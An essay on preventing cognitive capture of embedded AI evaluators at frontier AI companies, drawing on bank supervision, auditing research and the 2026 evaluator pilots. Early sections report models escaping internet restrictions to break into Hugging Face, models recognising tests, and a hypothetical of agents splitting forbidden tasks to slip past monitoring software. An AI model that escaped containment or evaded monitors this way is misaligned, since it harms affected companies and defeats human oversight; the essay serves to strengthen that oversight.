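# Preventing cognitive capture of resident technical supervisors inside AI companies

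## Who supervises AI companies from the inside, and what is cognitive capture?

A resident supervisor is an outside overseer who works inside a firm for long periods with access close to an employee's. Banks and nuclear power plants have had resident supervisors for decades. AI companies got their first in 2026, when small teams from independent research organisations began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The teams check how those models behave in training and how well the companies control the models they use internally.

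A supervisor who spends a year among a firm's engineers learns things that no outsider can, but may also come to see risk the way the engineers do, without any bribe or threat. Writers on financial regulation call this cognitive capture. It is hard to prevent because a captured supervisor and a well-informed one can write the same sentence in a report, and because many of the obvious ways to keep supervisors at a distance also limit what they can learn.

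### Why testing finished models was not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model only when it was nearly finished. Shortly before release, the company let them send it questions and tasks through an interface, but did not show them its own systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises three objections to this practice. First, companies use new models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) could do damage there, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the danger depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring software covers every place the model runs and how staff respond to alarms, and evaluators cannot test these by querying the model. Third, models can sometimes recognise a test,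 so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in actual use.

Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an on-site evaluator itself. But an incident earlier in 2026 supported much the same conclusion. During internal testing, OpenAI models bypassed the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, so a test of the finished product would have come too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces this and similar incidents to weaknesses in companies' internal monitoring and containment, which outsiders had not yet seriously examined. The paper adds that an on-site evaluator can ask the responsible engineer about an unexpected result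 and can examine systems too sensitive for the company to send out.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a level of access between that of an outside evaluator and a resident supervisor. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and a good deal of unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model, but it still depended on what the companies chose to share.

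### The arrangements of 2026

In the first on-site pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, that team could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

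In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

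Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Each company expected to invest $1 billion or more over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A METR team followed in October, as Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

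### State examiners and embedded evaluators

Amodei's comparison with banking omits a large difference in where the access comes from. US law empowers a bank examiner to look into all the affairs of a national bank and to question its officers under oath. Federal rules require the operator of a nuclear plant to give a resident inspector immediate access equal to that of the plant's regular employees, more or less the phrase the AI companies have adopted. The operator cannot withdraw this access if it dislikes a finding. Government examiners can usually also act on what they find. Peter Wills, who has made the fullest case for supervising AI companies in this way, defines supervision as the power to gather non-public information combined with the power to use discretion in acting on it. In his *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the second power ranges from giving informal advice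 to delaying product launches and, in extreme cases, revoking a licence.

An embedded evaluator is a resident supervisor at an AI company who comes from a private or nonprofit body and works under a contract with the company. The evaluator has only the access and powers that the contract grants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes such terms unusually openly. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site. It may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve the individual staff members. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained of the same shortfall across the programme. The word "embedded" therefore covers evaluators who can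 see rather different amounts of a company, some of whom stay too briefly to be called residents.

Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because it has no authority there that Anthropic could not revoke. That seems right about METR's legal position, but its work can still be useful because an evaluator without power can publish. In November METR released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and it put that disagreement at the top of its summary. One review from the first months of an arrangement is limited evidence,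 but it shows that an evaluator can have deep access to a company and still disagree with it publicly.

It also shows that an embedded evaluator can offer only a judgement. If a bank examiner's judgement becomes more lenient over the years, a successor can still use the law and its penalties, but an evaluator on contract cannot impose any.

### What cognitive capture is

Material capture, the older idea of capture, is bias that an overseer accepts for the sake of money, a future job or political support. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that politicians supply it in exchange for votes and money. For an evaluator at an AI company, the obvious temptation would be a job there or a renewed contract.

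Willem Buiter, an economist who had served on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, accused the US Federal Reserve of "cognitive regulatory capture" in a paper for its Jackson Hole conference in August 2008. He thought its officials had absorbed Wall Street's aims, interests and picture of reality "as if by osmosis", without being bought, and treated the financial sector's worries as though they were the whole economy's.

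In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss gave a stricter general definition of capture, in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This excludes a single lenient decision, which may be an ordinary error. The requirement of intent is harder to apply to Buiter's case, since a resident supervisor can adopt a firm's view simply because the firm is full of intelligent people who sincerely hold it.

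Cognitive capture is an overseer's adoption of the firm's assumptions and priorities to the point where its judgements favour the firm more than the evidence warrants. It can happen without anyone intending it. Defining capture relative to the evidence suits evaluators whose job is to report findings rather than to make rules. It also allows the supervisor to agree with the firm, which will often be right. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. That is a sensible aim, and a supervisor could fully achieve it without being captured. The problem starts when the supervisor adopts the company's sense of what is tolerable along with its knowledge.

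In an invented example, an evaluator at an AI company tests the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. In month one, she has agents attempt forty forbidden tasks, each split into steps that look harmless on their own, and the software misses six. Nobody knows whether an agent would split up a task this way without being told to, so the finding is ambiguous. She rates it "serious". In month twelve, she repeats the test and gets the same result, but this time she rates it "known and managed".

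Suppose that in month five an engineer told her about a second control, a permission system that ought to block the last step of any such task. She tested it on the six missed tasks, and it stopped them all. She lowered her rating because she had learned something since month one, and a competent stranger who read her file would probably lower it too. A rule against changing her mind would make her a worse evaluator.

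Now suppose that the engineer told her about the permission system and she never tried it. By month twelve the problem has a ticket number and a nickname. Everyone at the weekly meeting has heard of it, the engineer in charge of it is careful and likeable, and nothing bad has happened. Hardly any of this bears on whether the six tasks would get through. If her rating changed anyway, it changed more than the evidence justified. A single judgement like this shows what capture looks like, but it would take a run of them, all erring in the company's favour, to amount to capture.

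Actual cases will be less clear. The engineer's word is some evidence, and so is a year without an incident, though how much depends on whether anyone would have noticed one. The rating in month one may have been a newcomer's overreaction. The evaluator can't tell by introspection, because in both versions she would feel that she had come to understand the system better. (Psychologists have done a fair amount of research on how familiarity and loyalty have this effect.) The difference is whether she can point to something she checked.

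### The case for continuous supervision, and its price

The case for resident supervisors over annual visits, which might carry less risk of capture, starts from how little anyone knows about AI risk. Wills points out that the field changes fast enough to make detailed rules obsolete soon after a government writes them, and that many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so strict rules now might stifle useful work for no benefit. Supervision lets a government postpone the decision on whether to impose them. Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and build up expertise, and could impose stricter controls if they found something alarming. They would also learn of capabilities that a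 company had not announced and how it was using AI in its own work.

In the abstract of his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. He believes frontier AI meets these conditions.

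The main argument for continuous supervision is that much of the danger from AI may arise between product launches, while a company uses its newest models to build the next ones. Inspections tied to launches suit industries in which the danger arrives with the product, and an annual examination could easily miss danger that arises between launches. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, which weakens the usual objection that a dedicated team for each firm costs too much.

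Supporters of supervision acknowledge its risks. Wills lists capture by industry interests as the first risk of his proposal and links it to the gaps in expertise and pay between companies and the state. He calls excessive deference to industry "a weak form of regulatory capture". In their summary, Charnock and colleagues instead list three challenges: leaks of intellectual property, damage to the company's reputation or legal position, and the time the work takes. They do, however, want contracts to protect evaluators' independence.

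Wills's ordering looks better. Companies may hide information from supervisors under any kind of regulation, and a resident team is better placed than most to catch it. Capture, by contrast, becomes more likely with supervision. Because supervisors have discretion, a lenient judgement breaks no rule and so leaves no obvious trace. Few outsiders can check that judgement, because companies share secrets on condition that supervisors keep them. Long acquaintance with one firm makes supervisors useful, but it also exposes them every working day to that firm's view of itself. Wills thinks that careful design and good hiring can limit the danger. Banks, nuclear regulators and airlines have long tried to do this, with mixed results.

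## How does an overseer come to think like the firm?

In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators gave the banks much of what they asked for. Some regulators may have wanted later jobs in finance, but they could also point to respected economists who believed that freer financial markets served the public, and many officials seem to have sincerely believed it too. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why most of a community of regulators had come to accept a theory that many people disputed at the time.

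James Kwak, a law professor, thinks regulators respond to who makes an argument as well as to the argument itself. They are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. He calls this cultural capture. The term overlaps with cognitive capture, but Kwak also applies it where the industry's view is a reasonable reading of the public interest, so a culturally captured regulator may be right.

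### Identity, status and relationships

Social identification is the degree to which a person counts a group's successes, failures and reputation as their own. It takes very little to start. When experimenters sort strangers into groups at random, or by a trivial trait, the strangers give more money to members of their own group, punish them less and trust them more. Kwak also cites a study of Swiss officer trainees, who trusted trainees in their own platoon more than those in other platoons, even though the platoons had been assigned at random.

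He adds an anecdote about on-site supervision. In 2010 staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive who had flown in from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they worked for the bank's regulator, which kept a team in the building. (How widespread this attitude was among bank examiners is a matter for the history of banking supervision.)

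People also defer to those with high status, even when that status has nothing to do with the question. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz. The labels were effectively random, but those players received better offers in a bargaining game. Status has the most influence where people can't easily find things out for themselves. By the 1990s finance had wealth, glamour and several Nobel prizes. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model could still see which economists had endorsed it. An evaluator at an AI company may be in a similar position when the person explaining a safety measure also invented the technique behind it.

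The third influence, relationships, can work without admiration or a sense of belonging, because people care what others think of them, especially others they will see again. Kwak cites research on supermarket cashiers, whose speed depended on how fast the cashiers directly behind them worked, but only if their shifts overlapped enough for them to meet often. He also quotes a blogger who left a friendly meeting with US Treasury officials feeling more sympathy for them and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little", although the only material benefit offered was cookies. A resident supervisor is exposed to the same influence because she will keep meeting the engineers whose work looks bad in her reports.

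Kwak expects these influences to matter most where regulators resemble the people they regulate and mix with them, the issues are technical, and the industry has prestige and a social purpose that a regulator can share. Frontier AI companies fit this description at least as well as banks do. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their mission as making advanced AI turn out well for humanity. An evaluator who took the job out of worry about AI will meet people on the company's safety team who took theirs for the same reason, and will probably identify with them more easily than a bank examiner would with traders.

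The theory is hard to test on real decisions. Kwak says that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because a regulator always has other plausible reasons for her beliefs. He repeated the concession on his blog two years later in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), noting how hard it would be to find out, for example, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Most of the experiments he cites involve small sums of money and no judgement about risk. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews 39 works and counts ten proposed mechanisms. It also proposes 33 behavioural indicators for empirical research, which suggests that much of the measuring remains to be done.

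### Does identification change professional judgement?

Most of the direct evidence comes from auditors, who, like overseers, must know a firm well and still judge it. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment. Auditors with more experience, or a stronger attachment to their profession, were less likely to accept it. *Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015) found the same link between identification and acceptance among 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms.

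A survey can't establish whether auditors identified with a client before they began agreeing with it. An auditor whose client has always kept honest books may come to identify with the client and may also agree with it more often, for good reason.

*I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) is the closest study to the subject of resident supervision, because its 254 respondents were working supervisors. They worked at the two Dutch authorities that oversee banks, insurers and financial markets. One of these authorities, the central bank, also employed both researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Those who had spent more years in the industry before becoming supervisors identified with it slightly more. The correlation was 0.17, so past employment accounted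 for about 3% of the variation in how strongly they identified with it.

The evidence is thin for the paper's main claim, that supervisors who identify with the industry do their jobs worse. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match answers to personnel files. Instead, they asked supervisors to rate their own performance as their boss would, on items such as whether they completed their assigned duties. A captured supervisor could score well on all of these, and so could her captured boss. The simple correlation between identification with the industry and performance was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. A moderate negative effect (a standardised coefficient of −0.17) appeared only in a model that controlled for other variables, including how strongly people identified with being a supervisor.

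The study's more useful finding is that attachment to the industry went with lower ratings among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession, but not among those who identified strongly with it. However, people who felt attached to the profession also tended to feel attached to the industry (a correlation of 0.40), so an agency that hired for professional pride would not automatically get people who kept their distance from the industry.

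*The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (Bauer, 2015) tested whether identification itself changes auditors' judgement. Its two experiments deliberately varied how strongly auditors identified with a client they had no history with. Auditors who shared the client's values, and so identified with it more, agreed more with its preferred accounting. Reminding auditors of their professional identity removed this effect and made them more sceptical.

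In Bauer's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* (2011), auditors who identified more with the client agreed with it more in an ambiguous case, but a second experiment with a clear-cut case was inconclusive. This fits the idea that loyalty mainly affects judgment when the evidence leaves a question open, though an inconclusive result can't confirm it. Reminding auditors of their professional identity weakened the effect of identifying with the client. However, the thesis found no sign that auditors with a stronger professional identity agreed less with the client, even after the reminder.

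Internal auditors are in some ways a better comparison for resident supervisors, since they work all year inside the organisation they examine. In a laboratory experiment, Burt and Libby (2021), in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments*, asked internal auditors to rate the severity of weaknesses in a firm's controls. Among those who identified strongly with their organisation, a reminder of their profession raised the ratings. An evaluator deciding whether a hole in an AI company's monitoring is "serious" makes a similar judgement. Neither experiment shows how long the effect of a reminder lasts, and it may well fade by the third month in the same office.

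A resident supervisor can hardly avoid trying to see problems as the firm sees them, but doing so may also have a drawback. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes a study by Koch and Salterio of 144 German auditors who had at least four years' experience signing audit opinions. The researchers encouraged some to consider a problematic set of accounts from the client's perspective and others from their own audit firm's. Auditors who felt more affinity with the client asked for smaller corrections, but too much pressure from the client backfired. A company that threatened its evaluators might therefore get less leniency from them than one that was pleasant to work with.

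An evaluator can apparently like the engineers and want to serve the company well without losing her judgement, but that judgement is at risk if she starts to feel the company's embarrassments as her own. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that auditors who identified with a client, feeling at one with it, tended to be less objective, while those who were committed to the client tended to be more objective. The American Accounting Association (2017) also reported on a survey of 233 pairs of auditors and their contacts at client firms, whose results cast doubt on the common assumption that trust between the two undermines an auditor's scepticism.

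The experiments support the claim that identifying with a firm leads people to judge it more kindly, at least among auditors and in doubtful cases. Only surveys support the claim that working among a firm's staff, as resident supervisors would, leads people to identify with the firm, and the findings are inconsistent. Veltrop and de Haan write that time spent as a supervisor did not affect how much people identified with the industry, yet their regression shows identification rising slightly with years in the job (a coefficient of 0.14). Bauer's experiments also show that auditors can identify with a client they have only just met.

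### The firm's information and the firm's categories

A supervisor who felt no loyalty to the firm would still depend on it for most of what she knew. The CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* notes that financial firms have more information than their regulators, so the two must deal with each other constantly. It adds that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a particular relationship is essential or corrupting. Kwak mentions a variant that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which an interest group buries an agency in complex material. Overworked officials then fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting whoever seems most credible.

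An overseer will find it harder to notice a firm's categories than its facts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their own capital requirements with internal models. An official could check every number and still miss a risk that the model left out. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) treats capture as a cultural process, in a study of how rules on digital trade came to be part of international agreements. The title alludes to the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power can work by shaping what people want and notice, so that no open dispute arises.

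The evaluator in the earlier example borrowed a category of this sort when she downgraded a hole in the monitoring software from "serious" to "known and managed". A company has good reason to sort its problems by whether anyone is working on them, but how much harm they could do matters more to the public. Once the evaluator writes her reports in the company's terms, a dangerous problem that someone is working on diligently looks much like a harmless one, even though every sentence in the report may be accurate.

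The International Monetary Fund's failure to foresee the financial crisis suggests that overseers can come to think like the institutions they oversee without working in their offices or being paid by them. The Fund regularly reviews its member countries' economies, but its economists live mostly in Washington, visit for short periods and draw their salaries from the Fund. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, published in 2011 by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, lists groupthink and "intellectual capture" among the reasons the economists gave so little warning between 2004 and 2007. Fund staff had deferred to the central banks and finance ministries of rich countries, which had better data and large teams of well-regarded economists. Those economists had mostly had the same training as the Fund's own.

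Political pressure may explain some of the deference, since the United States is the Fund's largest shareholder and some staff told the evaluators that there were limits to how far they could criticise the most powerful members. The evaluators also had the benefit of hindsight, which makes past deference look more foolish than it may have looked then. Still, status and shared assumptions seem to explain a good part of it, even though the staff worked at a distance. Moving AI evaluators out of the building would not free them from either influence as long as they relied on the company for data and admired its researchers.

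#### Ten reassurances from one source

Dependence on insiders can mislead even a supervisor who weighs each statement carefully. Suppose she thinks a flaw in a company's monitoring software is 50% likely to be serious. Over the next few weeks, ten employees separately tell her it is probably fine. Each reassurance is weak evidence, because people tend to speak well of their colleagues' work. Say an employee would give one 90% of the time if the flaw were harmless and 72% of the time if it were serious. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much one reassurance should change her estimate, is then 72/90, or 0.8.

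Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply the odds that the flaw is serious by 0.8 for each independent piece of evidence. She starts at even odds, or 1. If the ten employees each formed their own view, she multiplies by 0.8 ten times and gets odds of about 0.107, a probability of about 10%, so she can reasonably move on to something else.

But if all ten are repeating what one engineer said at a meeting in the spring, she has heard one piece of evidence ten times. The odds are then 0.8 and the probability is about 44%, barely lower than where she began. If two people had looked into the flaw independently and the other eight were repeating what they said, the probability would be about 39%.

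People who have absorbed a colleague's view usually state it as their own, so a resident supervisor can't tell from conversation whether they reached it independently. An outsider might hear a reassurance once, in a briefing, but a resident hears it in the corridor, in a design document and over coffee, and is likely to mistake the repetition for confirmation. This can happen even if she doesn't identify with anyone or want to please them.

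Asking each person how they know would help, because most of the answers would trace back to the same meeting. A direct test would help more. If a serious flaw were only a tenth as likely as a harmless one to pass the test, a single pass would lower her estimate that the flaw is serious from 50% to about 9%, slightly further than ten independent colleagues could lower it.

### Moral seduction

So far the supervisor has had nothing to gain, whereas auditors depend on their clients for fees and sometimes for later jobs. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that few such professionals knowingly sell their opinions. They argue that most give in to pressures that build slowly without their noticing, while still believing that their decisions are justified. The paper calls this moral seduction.

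Part of the process is selective attention. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. People also try to stay consistent with their past decisions. Moore and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary audit. In the first year, the auditor allows a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor looks away because objecting would cast doubt on the previous year's decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the earlier errors, and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are working together to hide what happened.

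Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 also destroyed Andersen. They did not observe such a sequence year by year. The hypothesis is plausible partly because an auditor's objection immediately disappoints people she works with every day, whereas exposure if she approves bad books is uncertain and may be years away. An AI evaluator who called a gap in monitoring tolerable in March would face a small version of the same problem if the gap were slightly wider in June.

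An overseer with a record of tough findings can still come to think like the firm. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) predicted, and confirmed in an experiment, that auditors who had reported a serious defect in a client's financial controls would afterwards be more accepting of the client's aggressive accounting. The prediction comes from research on "licensing", the tendency of people who have just done something good to allow themselves a lapse. If evaluators behave the same way, METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November is good evidence that it was independent on that question, but weaker evidence that it will be independent on the next.

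*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), by three of the four researchers behind the moral seduction paper, tested part of the theory directly. In the first of its three experiments, 139 professional auditors judged five difficult cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Half imagined that the firm in question had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the firm's accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the second. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but by too little to rule out chance.

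These participants had good reason to be on guard, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". A sentence about an imaginary employer still influenced them. The researchers also varied the order of the questions to test whether people accept a biased figure more readily when someone else proposes it than when they must first work out their own, as the moral seduction paper had suggested. The order made no significant difference.

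The second experiment separated what people say from what they believe. Groups of four negotiated the sale of a company, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The 56 agents first advised their own side. Then they gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value that neither client would see. They would earn a bonus if it came close to the value set by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents still put the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

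Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the gains and some the prospect of further business, but their private estimates did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. The gap between the two sides appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but acquaintance had no significant effect on it.

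These null results support only limited conclusions. With 56 agents spread over six conditions, each experiment could have detected only a large effect, and a few minutes of chat is a poor substitute for a year in the same office. The agents also began as advocates, which a supervisor never does. The auditors in the first experiment did not, however, and their position resembles that of an embedded evaluator, who has a contract with the company she assesses. The experiments show that a role can bias a private belief without a large reward or a friendship.

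The experiments also show how little of this influence people can see in themselves. Most agents in the second experiment admitted that their role had influenced them. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together that explains about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. A supervisor who says she has allowed for the company's influence on her may be sincere and still have allowed for only a small part of it.

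## What happened when inspectors stayed close to banks, nuclear plants and airlines?

Experimenters can vary one influence at a time, but in real inspections several can act at once. An examiner who goes easy on a bank may have come to think like the bank, or she may have lacked the power to act, followed an instruction, had too many other banks to cover, or toned down her findings so that colleagues would agree to them. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know what the inspectors knew at the time, how seriously they took it, and who made the lenient decision. Official investigators recorded a good deal of this for several well-known failures.

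### The New York Fed before the financial crisis

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banking companies, and before the 2008 crisis it kept teams of examiners in their offices. In late spring 2009 its president, William Dudley, called David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor who had already advised it on how to examine banks. Beim (2014) recalled in Senate testimony that Dudley wanted a study of systemic risk. Beim and Christopher McCurdy of the New York Fed then interviewed the bank's staff, including supervisors, about the lessons of the crisis. The subject of capture came up even though nobody had asked them to look for it, which makes its appearance a little more telling.

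A number of the people they spoke to believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told them, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked him to take it out, and he refused. He said the officers offered no argument and were simply embarrassed.

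Examiners inside the banks needed good relations with bankers to do their work, and many thought a non-confrontational style would help. This resembles the influence of relationships that Kwak described. It can also be a sensible tactic, since an examiner who is rude to bankers will probably learn less. Beim and McCurdy also found that examiners were reluctant to press banks for changes, which is harder to defend as a way of gathering information.

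But much of what the staff described was deference to their own bosses. One person told the interviewers, "Until I know what my boss thinks I don't want to tell you." The New York Fed made decisions by consensus, and Beim and McCurdy thought this diluted findings and weakened the demands that reached a bank. An examiner in such an organisation could judge a bank just as an outsider would and still sign a weak letter.

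A captured examiner writes a mild first draft, while an examiner in an office that requires consensus may write a harsh one that is softened as it goes up the hierarchy. The interviews contain complaints of both kinds, but we can't tell from them how often either happened. The staff were also looking back on a disaster, when it was natural to remember having had doubts. Beim and McCurdy's work is good evidence that some supervisors saw capture around them, and somewhat stronger evidence that the New York Fed discouraged people from speaking up.

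### What Congress's auditors could check

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reviewed how three agencies that supervise banks guarded against capture, starting with the Federal Reserve. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Fed's board had not finished its system for managing risks across the organisation. This might limit the Fed's ability to deal with capture and other risks in its programme for supervising the largest institutions.

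For its 2019 review of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) read policies and analysed examiners' working papers. It made nine recommendations, including that the OCC's chief risk officer consider more factors when assessing the risk of capture. The OCC disagreed with five, appeared to agree with one and took no position on the other three, according to regreport.info's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019).

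The last of the three agencies was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) found that the FDIC's policies addressed capture but that its examiners' documentation was weak. The FDIC also had not fully implemented a process for reviewing the working papers of departing examiners. Such a review could catch material capture, in which an examiner goes easy on a bank while hoping to work there, but it would also reveal a sincere examiner whose standards had slipped.

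GAO examined safeguards but did not re-examine the banks to check the examiners' judgments, so its reviews give no estimate of how common capture was. Its complaint about documentation matters because nobody can tell afterwards whether the examiner or her superiors were lenient without a record of how a finding changed between the examiner's first version and the letter to the bank.

### The OCC's withdrawal from bank premises

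In 2013 the OCC invited five current and former supervisors, from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the International Monetary Fund, to criticise its work. They spent a little over a week on site, and warned that this was too short for a detailed analysis. They observed that some examiners had worked at the same bank for many years, and might "get stale" and grow too familiar with its middle managers (OCC, 2013). The team advised the OCC to move most of them into shared OCC offices and keep resident examination, but on a much smaller scale.

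The team mentioned "perceptions of regulatory capture", but most of its reasons for the move were different. Examiners based in separate banks rarely talked to one another, and specialists could cover several banks if they were not tied to one. The team also thought that an examiner who had seen only one bank's controls for years might assume they were adequate because she had nothing to compare them with. This mistake produces the same lenient judgement as social identification, but she could make it even if she disliked the bank's staff. The remedy is experience of other firms, and moving her to an office outside the bank might not give her that.

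OCC staff also described a reason for leniency unrelated to familiarity. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and the law imposes restrictions on some banks that fall from 2 to 3. Some examiners hesitated to downgrade a borderline bank, called a "dirty 2", because they thought the automatic restrictions were too harsh for that bank. An outsider who saw only the rating could easily mistake this leniency for capture.

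The OCC (2014) replied that it would reduce the number of examiners on site over time and expand its group of off-site specialists from 21 to 100. It also planned to move examiners to another bank every five years in cities with several large banks. When the reviewers returned in 2016, they found that off-site staff made up a larger share of the total, mostly because the specialist group had grown. Most examiners assigned to a particular large bank still sat in that bank, and the reviewers classed both relocation and rotation as only "partially implemented" (OCC, 2016).

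In December 2017 Joseph Otting, a former banker in his second week as head of the OCC, dropped the plan to move examiners out of the big banks as impractical. The agency cited Manhattan rents and the time examiners would waste travelling. According to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*, about 65% of the OCC's large-bank examiners still worked on site, the same share as two years earlier, and their number had risen from 430 to 517. The New York Fed had a similar plan for its roughly 200 resident examiners, but only a few had moved. So few examiners moved off site that these plans can't show whether distance makes examiners tougher.

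Keith Noreika, who ran the OCC for several months in 2017, did not believe that working on site led to capture. In his experience as a lawyer for banks, the examiners' rooms were "entirely sacred space", and bankers could not even eat lunch with them. His dealings with examiners were limited, so this is weak evidence about what they came to think, but it counts against the idea that resident examiners spend their days chatting with bankers. Separate rooms and lunches reduce opportunities for friendship, but an examiner still depends on the bank for information and lacks other banks to compare it with.

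### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers withdrew about $42 billion. It had bought large amounts of long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the Fed's part in the failure and published it seven weeks later.

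The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had noticed weaknesses in its governance, its management of interest-rate risk and its plans for a sudden loss of deposits. Supervisors who had come to see the bank as its managers did would presumably have found little wrong with it. Barr concluded that the examiners had not grasped how serious the weaknesses were as the bank grew, and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

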